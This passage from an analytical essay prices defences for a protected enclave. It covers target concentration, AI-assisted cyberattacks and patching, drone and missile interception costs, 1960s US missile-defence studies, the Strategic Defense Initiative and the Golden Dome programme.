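These results hold only if p stays well below one and failures are independent. An enclave's filters, doors and guards may meet both conditions against many weak attackers, but adding layers achieves little against one attacker who can beat almost any layer.

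### Concentrating what is worth protecting

The defender can also change which targets are available to attack. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, define a system's defensibility as the share of its total value that a given defence would save in an attack. They assume that the attacker sees which sites are defended and a defended site is perfectly safe.

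They apply this to estimates of annual property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, treating each area as one target. The total is $719 million, of which New York accounts for $413 million and Chicago for $115 million. With no defences, a single attack hits New York and leaves $306 million intact. If the defender protects New York, the attack hits Chicago instead and leaves $604 million intact. Protecting one area therefore saves $298 million, or 41 percent of the total. Averaged over defences of one to ten areas, defensibility is 53 percent.

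For comparison, Bier and Gutfraind invented ten targets of more similar value, with the top two worth 719 and 712. Protecting the first moves the attack to the second, so it saves only about 0.1 percent of the total value. Average defensibility is 2.5 percent. The comparison favours enclaves, because a community that gathers its most important people and stores in one place can protect much of what it values with a single defence.

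However, concentration also makes it obvious where to attack. If New York is undefended, one attack there destroys 57 percent of the total value. If the same $719 million were spread evenly over ten cities, one attack could destroy only $72 million, even with no defence. With concentration, an attack could still destroy $115 million in Chicago after the defender has protected New York. Concentration leads to a smaller loss only when the defender protects Chicago too, which leaves San Francisco, at $57 million, as the largest target.

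Assuming perfect protection also favours the defender. If New York's defence failed more than 28 percent of the time, an attacker trying to cause the most damage would still choose New York over an undefended Chicago. High defensibility means that spending money would improve the outcome, but the outcome could still be bad. Putting everything in one enclave makes sense if the defender can cover nearly all the routes into it; otherwise, several smaller places are safer.

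Defence helps less when attacker and defender value different things. In Bier and Gutfraind's airport example, the defender protects Chicago, which has the most departures, but the attacker chooses Los Angeles because it has the most people, so the first defence saves nothing. Random threats also reduce the advantage of concentration, lowering average defensibility for the ten cities from 53 percent to under 9 percent.

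### Computer security in 2026

The most direct recent test of the model comes from computer networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute, a British government body, had secured the network more strongly than its earlier test networks and had not deliberately planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

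This fits the early phase of the model, in which more capability lets the attacker find gaps that the defender has left. It does not show how much breaking into a real company would cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards were off, that a setup error gave it a head start, and that no security team was watching. The network's layers could therefore block an intruder but could not give anyone time to respond.

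The result still suggests that layers alone are a poor defence. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent. If the network had ten equal, independent layers, each would fail at least about 97.5 percent of the time. It would then take more than 270 such layers to cut the chance of a breach in one attempt to 1 in 1,000. Stronger layers and a guard who responds would be far cheaper than adding that many layers.

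Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, which is consistent with a few systems being close to full coverage, though a more capable model could still find a gap in them.

Defenders are using AI to find flaws too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Such efforts lead towards the later, defensive phase. But nobody knows N for this software, and the record numbers of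 repairs show that many flaws remained to be found. A fall in discoveries while the search continued at the same intensity would be a better sign of saturation.

Three weeks later the centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Defenders already knew how to close them. The vulnerability model leaves out such attacks because, in the model, a flaw counts as repaired once the defender has found it.

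Many organisations take much longer than that. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that reasoning about scaling assumes defenders recognise a risk and invest early enough, and that many companies do neither. In the ten-flaw example, suppose each side finds nine flaws but the defender installs only three of its nine repairs. The attacker then has 6.3 usable flaws on average instead of 0.9. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so slow patching can give them an advantage from a flaw that both sides know about.

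AI may not speed up this part of the work as much. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers can accept a tool that sometimes breaks the system it is used on, but a hospital or power company cannot.

In December the centre advised exposing less to the internet and installing repairs within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Exposing less reduces N. If the example system had five flaws instead of ten, an effort of five would find them all. An enclave can go further than most companies by keeping its air supply, water pumps and doors off any network and training its residents to work them by hand.

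## Pricing a defence against drones and conventional missiles

A defence against drones and conventional missiles is easier to price than a defence against other threats, because armies have recently fired thousands of these weapons at working defences. The evidence comes from Russia's campaign against Ukraine and from two wars with Iran. For twelve days in June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel. From 28 February to 8 April 2026, it fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. These attacks were damaging rather than catastrophic, so a defence could let some weapons through and still succeed.

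The cheapest weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated its price at $20,000 to $50,000, according to Middle East Eye, but United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, put the upper end at $100,000 or more. The fullest list of Iranian missile prices is in Cicurel's *Burn Rate* (2025), a study for JINSA, an American think tank that favours close ties with Israel. American prices come from *Last Rounds?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and from a summary of it, Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026). The defence news site C4ISRNET (2026) priced Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase and destroy attacking drones in the air.

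| Use | Weapon | Price each | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Shahed drone | $20,000–50,000 | Middle East Eye, March 2026 |
| Attack | Iranian short-range ballistic missile | $150,000–3.5 million | Cicurel, July 2025 |
| Attack | Iranian medium-range ballistic missile | $250,000–8 million | Cicurel, July 2025 |
| Attack | American JASSM cruise missile | $2.6 million | CSIS, April 2026 |
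| Defence | Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | C4ISRNET, March 2026 |
| Defence | Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | CSIS, April 2026 |
| Defence | Israeli Arrow interceptor | $2–3 million | Cicurel, July 2025 |
| Defence | Patriot interceptor (PAC-3 MSE) | $3.9 million | Small Wars Journal, May 2026 |
| Defence | THAAD interceptor | $15.5 million | Small Wars Journal, May 2026 |
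| Defence | SM-3 ship-launched interceptor | $28.7 million | Small Wars Journal, May 2026 |

The last four interceptors can stop ballistic missiles, and the cheaper ones cannot.

### From price per shot to cost per kill

Defenders often fire more than one interceptor at each weapon, and they also pay for radars, launchers and crews. The cost of destroying one attacking weapon is therefore:

C = n × p + F/K

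Here n is the number of interceptors fired per weapon destroyed, p is the price of each interceptor, F is the campaign's share of the fixed costs, and K is the number of weapons destroyed. Someone deciding whether to build a defence should count F in full, but once the radars and crews are in place, stopping one more weapon costs only n × p.

According to Cicurel, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, on 23 June 2025, and the Americans destroyed 13 of them with about 30 Patriots. The number of interceptors fired per missile destroyed, n, was therefore about 2.3. At the 2025 price of $3.7 million each, the Patriots cost about $111 million, or $8.5 million per missile destroyed. Iran spent between $2.1 million and $49 million, depending on which missiles it used, so the defenders spent between $2 and $53 for each dollar Iran spent. The missile that got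 through damaged a communications dome worth $15 million. The Patriots were worth firing if the other 13 missiles would have done more than $8.5 million of damage each.

Fixed costs matter most when the interceptors are cheap. Suppose radars and crews cost $50 million over a campaign. If the defence shoots down 1,000 weapons, they add $50,000 to the cost of each kill, which is trivial compared with the price of a Patriot missile but ten times the price of an interceptor drone. If only ten weapons arrive, they add $5 million per kill. A small enclave that expects few attacks will therefore pay far more per kill than a country under daily bombardment, even with the same equipment.

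Guns, jammers and lasers take this further, since each extra shot costs little and nearly all the expense is in F. CSIS rates radar-controlled guns as excellent for protecting a particular site from drones, but falling shells limit their use in populated areas. Israel has added a laser, Iron Beam, to its defences against short-range rockets, but does not use it against ballistic missiles. Hammes (2021) argued in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* that lasers would favour defenders on land, who can draw on the national grid while attackers must carry their own power. An enclave cut off from the grid would have to run its lasers on its own generators.

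### An expensive interceptor that was worth firing

In the June 2025 war, Israel and the United States used interceptors that mostly cost more than the missiles they destroyed. Cicurel counts 574 missiles fired at Israel. The defenders let about 316 fall on unpopulated areas and tried to intercept the other 258. They destroyed 201, and the remaining 57 hit populated areas. Most of the missiles were probably Emads, which cost $250,000 each, or Ghadrs, which cost $5 million each. A THAAD interceptor cost $12.7 million at the time.

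Cicurel's estimate of $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion for all the interceptors, including those at Al Udeid, is almost certainly too low. It is based on the defenders of Israel using 193 interceptors, which is fewer than the missiles they destroyed. Cicurel extrapolated from one photographer's videos and left out interceptors fired from ships. CSIS later reported that the defenders used more than 150 THAADs and about 80 SM-3s. Adding Cicurel's count of 101 Arrows, and using the 2026 price for the SM-3s, brings the total to about $4.5 billion, or $22 million per missile destroyed.

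If two-thirds of Iran's missiles were Emads and the rest Ghadrs, together they cost about $1 billion, and the defenders spent more than $4 for each dollar the attack cost. The Israeli prime minister's figure of $11.5 million per missile would reduce that to about 70 cents, but that figure probably includes fuel and maintenance.

The result is different if the cost of the interceptors is compared with the damage they prevented. The Israeli defence ministry estimated that interception prevented more than $15 billion of property damage, as reported in FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025). According to JNS, the ministry also said this was seven times the damage Israel suffered. That puts the actual damage at about $2.1 billion, or $38 million for each of the 57 hits. At the same rate, the 201 missiles destroyed would have done $7.6 billion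 of damage, which is half the ministry's figure but $3 billion more than the interceptors cost. That $3 billion would also have to cover the war's share of the cost of radars, launchers and crews.

Those sums do not include the value of lives. The attacks killed 28 civilians, and the missiles that the defenders destroyed might have killed about 100 more if they had been as deadly as those that got through.

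The defenders also saved a great deal by ignoring missiles that were going to miss. A compact enclave could do the same if an attacker fired at the whole region, but not if the attacker aimed at the enclave itself.

### A cheap interceptor that wins on both counts

Russia launched about 130 Shaheds a week before September 2024 and as many as 1,100 a week within the following six months, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Using a $3 million Patriot against a $35,000 drone costs the defender about $85 for each dollar the attacker spends, even if the first shot hits. By July 2025, sixteen Ukrainian companies had developed interceptor drones, some costing as little as $1,000, compared with $430,000 for a German IRIS-T missile, according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

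By early 2026, the interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, a kill takes 1.7 interceptors on average and costs $5,000 to $8,300. RazomUA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”* quotes President Zelenskyy's more cautious figure of about $10,000 per kill, or 29 percent of the price of a $35,000 Shahed. Radars and crews could add another $25,000 per kill before the defence cost as much as the attack. At $10,000 per kill, the defence also saves more than it spends if the average Shahed would do more than $10,000 of damage, a low threshold for a bomb aimed at a city.

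Russia mixes decoys with its Shaheds, which raises the cost of defence. If half the targets were decoys that cost Russia nothing, Ukraine would spend $20,000 for each real Shahed it destroyed, which is still less than the Shahed cost Russia.

Grieco estimated in Semafor that in March 2026 the United Arab Emirates was spending $20 to $28 on defence for every dollar Iran spent on drones. Relative to the cost of the attack, Ukraine's interceptor drones were 70 to 100 times cheaper than the Emirati defence, against much the same weapon. The ratios differed because the two countries had bought different defences beforehand.

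In less than two years, the new interceptors made a prohibitively expensive defence cheap, and they also improved its results. In February 2026 they accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv. Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*).

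Russia responded within a few months with jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to stop a smaller share of all drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). In the last week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91 percent of the others. A planner would have to recalculate the ratio for jet-powered drones from their price and the price of whatever can catch them.

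### What got through

Average interception rates can hide a defence that is getting worse. In the 2026 war, Iran fired about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) puts the interception rate at about 92 percent up to 27 March and the number of people killed in Israel at 20 over the whole war. But JINSA's figures in The Jerusalem Post show that the share of missiles hitting populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent from 13 to 22 March. Many of the later missiles scattered small bombs before an interceptor could reach them, and Israel reportedly let some through to save interceptors.

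Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Emirates had stopped 1,342 of 1,422 drones (94 percent) by 8 March, and that the government published less about its success rate after that. Late in the campaign, Aletihad reported an official toll of 13 dead and 217 injured.

Qatar stopped 63 of the first 65 missiles and 11 of the first 12 drones, but later in March an Iranian strike hit its gas plant at Ras Laffan. Semafor's *Attack on Ras Laffan LNG facility in Qatar jolts gas markets* (2026) reported that the damage would cut the country's gas exports by about 17 percent for three to five years and could cost $20 billion a year. Even three years of those losses would be more than ten times the price of all the interceptors fired in June 2025. The value of the few targets hit can therefore matter more than the interception rate.

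Ukraine's interception rate is high, but the attacks are so large that many drones still get through. In the week of 22–28 November, 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others got past the defences (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Russian strikes of all kinds killed 534 civilians in October (h.ua, 2026, *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада*).

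### Stocks and production

A defence with a good cost ratio still fails when it runs out of interceptors. If a defender starts with S interceptors, uses u a day and receives r a day, the stock lasts S/(u − r) days. If r is at least u, the stock never runs out.

The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the 2026 war and used about 31 a day during it. The manufacturer makes 600 a year, or 1.6 a day. Even if the United States had received all of them, its stock would have lasted only 79 days at that rate of use. Each day of fighting used up 19 days of production. The gap was wider for THAAD interceptors. Cronkite News (2026) reported an estimate that 198 were fired in 16 days, about two years' output. By late July, the country had between 759 and 827 Patriots and between 234 and 278 THAADs left, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

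More money cannot fix the munitions shortage quickly, because CSIS calculates that a new order takes about 52 months to arrive in full. The manufacturer plans to make 2,000 Patriot missiles a year, but not until 2030. In November 2026, *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) still described a few American munitions as critically short.

Ukraine could stop few ballistic missiles once its stock of interceptors was gone. Russia fired an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in 83 days that autumn, and Ukraine stopped 26 of them, or 8 percent, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Zelenskyy said only 12 Patriots a month were arriving. At the Al Udeid rate of 2.3 per kill, 12 Patriots would stop about five missiles, while Russia was firing about 120 a month. Engaging all of them would take some 276 Patriots a month, which would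 cost $1.1 billion and is more than five times what the factory makes. European countries had already paid for some of the interceptors Ukraine was waiting for, but the Pentagon had not approved their delivery. An enclave that imports its interceptors depends on the supplier's priorities as well as its own budget.

By early 2026, Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security. In one of the heaviest weeks in May, Russia launched about 360 drones a day. At the 1,000-a-day rate, Ukraine could have sent two interceptors against each without drawing on its stocks.

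Attackers run short of weapons too, and a defender can speed this up by attacking their launchers. Iran's missile launches fell by 90 percent after the first week of the 2026 war, while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing the country. Most enclaves have no bombers, so they should plan for an attack that continues at full strength until the attacker runs out of weapons or chooses to stop.

### If one arrival were enough

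These interception rates are all too low to protect an enclave that a single drone could destroy. At the Emirates' rate of 94 percent, the chance of stopping all of 20 drones is about 31 percent, if each interception is independent of the others. Even at the 99 percent that Israel reported against Iranian drones in June 2025, at least one of 100 drones would probably get through.

Using more interceptors per target would stop more drones but use up much of the price advantage. If each interceptor drone succeeds 60 percent of the time, a defender needs eight per target to have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping all the drones in a 100-Shahed attack. Launching all eight at once costs $24,000 to $40,000 per $35,000 Shahed, so the defence roughly breaks even. If the defender can launch them one at a time and stop after a hit, it uses 1.7 per target on average, and the cost stays below $8,300.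 Faster jet-powered drones leave less time for repeated attempts.

Even a country that can absorb hundreds of hits may have a few sites it cannot lose. In the Gulf these are the power and desalination plants. According to an analysis in Semafor, attacks on them would make the region "effectively uninhabitable". A defender with limited interceptors could concentrate them around those plants and accept that more drones and missiles will get through elsewhere.

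## Pricing a defence that intercepts nuclear missiles

In the early 1960s, American planners tried to estimate the cost of keeping most of the population alive through a Soviet nuclear attack. The country could survive the loss of some cities, so the planners first had to decide how many losses to accept. That decision affected the cost ratio more than the size of the attack did.

### The 1964 studies

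Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general in the Pentagon's research office, led the work. His team wanted to know how many Americans would survive if the Soviet Union spent one sum on causing damage and the United States spent another on limiting it. The United States could spend its money on fallout shelters, interceptors around cities, defences against bombers, or weapons to strike Soviet missiles before launch.

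*Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) describes a method for pricing defences against nuclear missiles. A contractor used census data to draw circles with a radius of about five miles, roughly the lethal radius of a one-megaton bomb, and ranked them by population and industry. The team assumed that Soviet planners would aim each missile where it would destroy the most, and would change their aim once they saw the defences. Without these assumptions, the results would have overstated the value of defence. For each type of defence, the team plotted the number of survivors against spending. It then moved money between types until an extra dollar would save the same number of people whichever type it was spent on.

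In this model, interceptors determine how many missiles an attacker must send to be sure of destroying a city. A sensible attacker hits undefended places first, and attacks a defended city only when no easier target offers as much destruction per missile.

The table gives results from the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), which Kent's team finished in January. The results cover interceptors around cities and assume that the country has already bought fallout shelters. A dollar then bought roughly what ten dollars buy now. The last column divides the defender's cost by $25 million, the team's estimate of the cost of one reliable Soviet missile.

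| Industry surviving | Population surviving | Cost to offset one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | $80 million | 3.2 |
| 60% | 69% | $140 million | 5.6 |
| 70% | 75% | $260 million | 10 |
| 80% | 82% | $500 million | 20 |

Each ratio was roughly constant over a wide range of attack sizes, which fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that missile defence does not become cheaper with scale. But the ratio rose more than sixfold as the share of industry the defender aimed to save went from 50 to 80 percent, because the defender protects the richest cities first and then has to buy the same radars for places where they save less industry.

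Strikes on Soviet missile sites made the cost ratio look much better for the defence. If the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each site, the United States could offset each extra dollar of Soviet spending on attack for about 90 cents, even with 70 percent of industry surviving. If the Soviet Union put each missile at its own site, that cost rose to $3.

In September the team produced a fuller version, the Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), which added submarine hunting and long-range fighters. In one of its main cases, the United States had to spend 40 cents per Soviet dollar to save half the population, 80 cents to save 70 percent, and $1.40 to save 85 percent. But this case assumed that American missiles hit Soviet silos, ports and airfields first, leaving only the remaining forces to attack American cities. Few enclaves could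 strike an attacker's forces like this, so the ratios in the table are a better guide for them.

Kent later thought the September figures were too low. By his account, the team realised belatedly that it had used the official rouble-dollar exchange rate. With Soviet missiles priced like American ones, the ratio was about 2 at 70 percent survival and probably 6 at 90 percent. His account is hard to reconcile with the published study, in which the team described pricing Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had made them. The exact corrections are therefore doubtful, though Kent says the team showed them to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense.

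McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. Critics would point out that 70 percent survival meant about 60 million dead. McNamara proposed negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defences, and the two countries signed one in 1972.

### What makes one more missile so expensive to stop

Defence costs more in the table than the price of interceptors alone would suggest, largely because the defender has to duplicate them at every city the attacker might choose. An interceptor cost $1.25 million, and a Soviet missile aimed at a defended city might release a warhead and ten other objects. One interceptor for each object would cost about $14 million, less than the missile itself. But the attacker chooses the target on the day of the attack, while the defender has to install the interceptors years earlier. To be ready for one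 more missile at any of 30 cities, the defender needs 30 extra sets of interceptors, which cost more than $400 million. The team's model was subtler than this calculation.

Longer-range interceptors reduce the duplication, because one battery can protect many cities. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966) describes a planned interceptor, Spartan, with a range of over 400 nautical miles. About a dozen batteries could give some cover to the whole country. But Spartan would meet its targets in space, where a light decoy balloon travels just as a warhead does. The atmosphere slows the balloons and exposes them, so a second interceptor, Sprint, would wait until the objects entered the atmosphere. By then it could protect only the area within about 25 miles, so the defender would again have to buy a battery for every city.

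Kent worked through the effect of decoys at a meeting in 1991. In his example, 1,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, and the defender has 200 interceptors that each work 70 percent of the time. The defence destroys 140 warheads and saves 14 percent of the country's value. If the attacker gives up 20 warheads to make room for 400 decoy balloons, the defence saves 11 percent. With 800 balloons in the same space, it saves less than 9 percent.

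An attacker who doesn't trust decoys can use several small warheads instead. In the September study, Nike-X, the American defence system that included Sprint, cost about $2 million for each object it shot down. A thousand pounds of missile payload could carry five small warheads, so stopping them cost about $10 million. Adding that payload on new submarine missiles cost about $7 million. The defender would spend about $1.40 for each dollar the attacker spent, even if every interceptor hit a real warhead.

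An attack can also overload a single site, which planners called saturation. This is the reverse of a defender saturating the attack surface. If a battery can engage 30 objects in the seconds available, the thirty-first gets through whether the battery has 30 interceptors or 300. This limits how many warheads a city's defence can force an attacker to use. The radars of Nike-Zeus, the system before Nike-X, were easy to overload because they had to turn mechanically to follow their targets. The Army had wanted to deploy Nike-Zeus in 1959 for $13 billion to $14 billion. McNamara thought the country would have had to replace most of it almost before it was working.

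Attackers may strike the defences first, because every warhead aimed at an interceptor site uses up an interceptor, and one that gets through destroys all the interceptors left there. In the late 1960s, American planners suspected that the Soviet Union was building 40 interceptor sites around Tallinn. Kent assumed that each site had 15 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success. If the United States fired 1,000 warheads at targets beyond the sites, 520 would reach them. If it first aimed 160 of those warheads at the sites, 696 of the other 840 would reach their targets.

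Radars are vulnerable even without a direct hit. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that blocks radar, and the defender's own nuclear-armed interceptors could have the same effect. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many explosions it would take to blind the American system.

Interceptors in orbit avoid most decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor must already be close by, but a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world. In 1964, Kent's team examined an Air Force concept called BAMBI, whose interceptors had a range of 200 nautical miles. Ten satellites could cover the Soviet launch areas, but keeping ten there would have required 270 in orbit and cost $5 billion for five years.

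Each satellite carried three interceptors, so about 30 would be in range at any time. If 60 percent of them worked, they would destroy 18 missiles from a salvo spread across the region, at a cost of nearly $280 million per missile. The team estimated that destroying a missile in its silo would cost $27 million to $38 million. If the Soviet Union launched all the missiles from one district, only the satellite overhead could respond.

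### The Nitze criteria and the Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan reopened the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defending the whole country, partly from space. In February 1985 his arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, set conditions for deploying any system it produced. Time reported two of them. The system had to be survivable, since otherwise the defences would be "tempting targets for a first strike". It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning its cost-exchange ratio had to be below one. Arms Control Wonk (2010) lists feasibility as another condition.

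Nitze wanted the ratio below one because, if extra missiles were cheaper than extra defences, each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The survivability condition matters as much, because a low ratio helps little if the attacker can destroy the defence before using its missiles. An attacker could have opened a gap in BAMBI by destroying only the ten satellites within range, out of 270, and the gap would have lasted until others arrived.

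Soviet officials warned that they would add missiles if SDI went ahead. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's speech quotes an American official who thought the administration had only "various fancy theories" for combining SDI with deep cuts in missiles. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, SDI supporters who worked under the Secretary of Defense suspected Nitze of wanting to trade the programme for an arms agreement.

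The two sides' cost estimates were far apart. *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 percent as much as the defence. Heritage replied that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics assumed, so the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound objection. The Soviet Union had an obvious motive to give a low figure, and Heritage was pricing a defence that nobody had designed in detail.

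By 1991 the first Bush administration had reduced SDI's aim to stopping limited attacks of up to 200 warheads, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the programme. The United States had not deployed a national defence by then, so nobody had shown that one could meet Nitze's conditions.

### Why missile silos are easier to defend than cities

In a 1966 memorandum, McNamara considered using the same light version of Nike-X to protect both cities and silos. Against the Soviet forces expected in 1974, this defence would have cut American deaths in an all-out attack by 15 percent, from 100 million to 85 million. Against a much stronger threat to the silos in the same year, it would have roughly tripled the number of surviving Minuteman missiles, from 90 to 280.

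The additional equipment for the silos cost about $660 million, or $3.5 million for each missile saved. Charging the whole $4 billion system to the silos' defence raised that to about $22 million. Kent's team had estimated the five-year cost of a reliable Minuteman at $12 million, so whether the defence was cheaper than buying more missiles depended on how much of the shared radars' cost was charged to the silos' defence. If the Soviet Union attacked those radars first, 90 fewer missiles might survive.

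Silos are easier to defend than cities because their concrete can withstand a near miss and because they are interchangeable. A country that needs 200 missiles for retaliation can rely on any 200 that survive, so it can use preferential defence, which means secretly protecting some targets and leaving the rest undefended.

Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and either one would destroy its silo. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that can reach any silo, each with a 50 percent chance of success. Using one interceptor per silo saves none of them, because the other warhead always gets through. But if the defender secretly chooses 250 silos and fires two interceptors at each warhead heading for them, about 140 silos survive.

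If the attacker doubles its force to 4,000 warheads, the defender can protect only 83 silos and fire three interceptors at each warhead aimed at them. About 49 silos survive. Most of the additional 2,000 warheads are aimed at undefended silos. As with the ten towns in the earlier example, the result depends on secrecy. An attacker who knew which 250 silos were defended could overwhelm their defences and destroy all 1,000.

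The defender also needs a radar that can tell where each warhead is going. In Kent's 1991 example, 200 interceptors could save 14 percent of national value without this information and about 31 percent with it, because the defender could then use them all on warheads heading for the most valuable targets. Kent therefore advised against letting the Soviet Union build such radars in its north.

A cheaper way to hide a target is to build empty copies of it. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who did not know which shelters held missiles would have needed 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all 200, or 23 per missile.

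Interceptors would have multiplied this advantage. Suppose each missile travelled with one hidden interceptor that always stopped the first warhead aimed at its shelter. The 200 interceptors would then force the attacker to send two warheads to every shelter instead of one, or 4,600 more in total. If the interceptors worked half the time, about 100 missiles would survive an attack with one warhead per shelter.

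President Reagan cancelled the shelter plan in 1981. Many people in Nevada and Utah had opposed it, and the Soviet Union might have been able to add warheads as quickly as the United States added shelters. Like any hiding scheme, the plan also depended on the attacker never learning which shelters held missiles.

### What an enclave can copy

A group of many small enclaves could use preferential defence if the aim were for any one community to survive. The ratio would then be much closer to the one for silos than to the one for cities. The people in the undefended enclaves would die, and they might not agree to join if they knew this beforehand. Moving everyone at random among shelters would be fairer, but people are harder to hide than missiles because they need deliveries, give off heat and carry telephones.

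A single enclave needs interceptors in only one place, but the attacker can concentrate on that place, and the enclave has to pay all the fixed costs itself. For Nike-X, the September study put the fixed costs at $2.4 billion and the additional cost at $2 million for each object shot down. A country that shot down 2,000 objects would therefore pay $3.2 million per object, while an enclave that shot down 20 would pay $122 million per object. Realistically, an enclave could have this kind of protection only if a national system covered it.

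A remote enclave may not need interceptors if the attacker has better targets. Under the most efficient defence in the January study, each missile fired at a defended city could still destroy about 0.055 percent of the country's manufacturing. An attacker trying to do the most damage with a limited arsenal would rarely fire one at a remote village with less manufacturing than that. Being a low-value target gives no protection against an attacker who wants to leave no survivors, or against fallout from attacks elsewhere.

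### Golden Dome

The United States is trying again to build a national missile defence, called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. Trump first priced it at $175 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) puts the current budget at $185 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that developing, deploying and operating a system for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion. The office had no detailed plan to work from, so it priced an illustrative design based on the President's order. Part of the gap between estimates may therefore come from pricing different systems. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that even the $1.2 trillion system would probably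 fail to stop an all-out attack.

More than half the money goes on interceptors in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the design has 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. They have to orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres to reach a missile within three to five minutes of launch, and air drag at that height limits their working life to five years. The country would therefore have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. Over 20 years it would buy about 31,000, and roughly three-quarters of the spending on them would go on replacements.

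Estimates for small attacks are also high. In May 2025 the budget office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) notes that the new total is roughly double the office's first assessment. The American Physical Society's 2025 study found that even attempting to counter ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would require about 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

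That is 1,600 interceptors for each missile. If each satellite carried one interceptor and cost $22 million, offsetting one more missile in the salvo would cost $35 billion, and the satellites would need replacing after five years. Even if the missile cost $200 million, the defender would spend about $175 for each dollar the attacker spent. The ratio would fall if the missiles came from widely separated places or over several hours, because the same constellation could engage more of them. But the attacker controls the timing, and the ratio would still be far above one if satellites became ten times cheaper.

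Supporters can argue that the ratio matters less against a small arsenal. A poor country may be unable to build many more missiles at any price, while the United States can afford to outspend it. McNamara recommended a light defence against China on similar grounds. He estimated that an investment of about $3.5 billion would cut American deaths from 5 million to zero in an attack with 25 Chinese missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack with 75. He also expected the light system to give very good protection against an accidental launch, where an adversary's budget doesn't matter.

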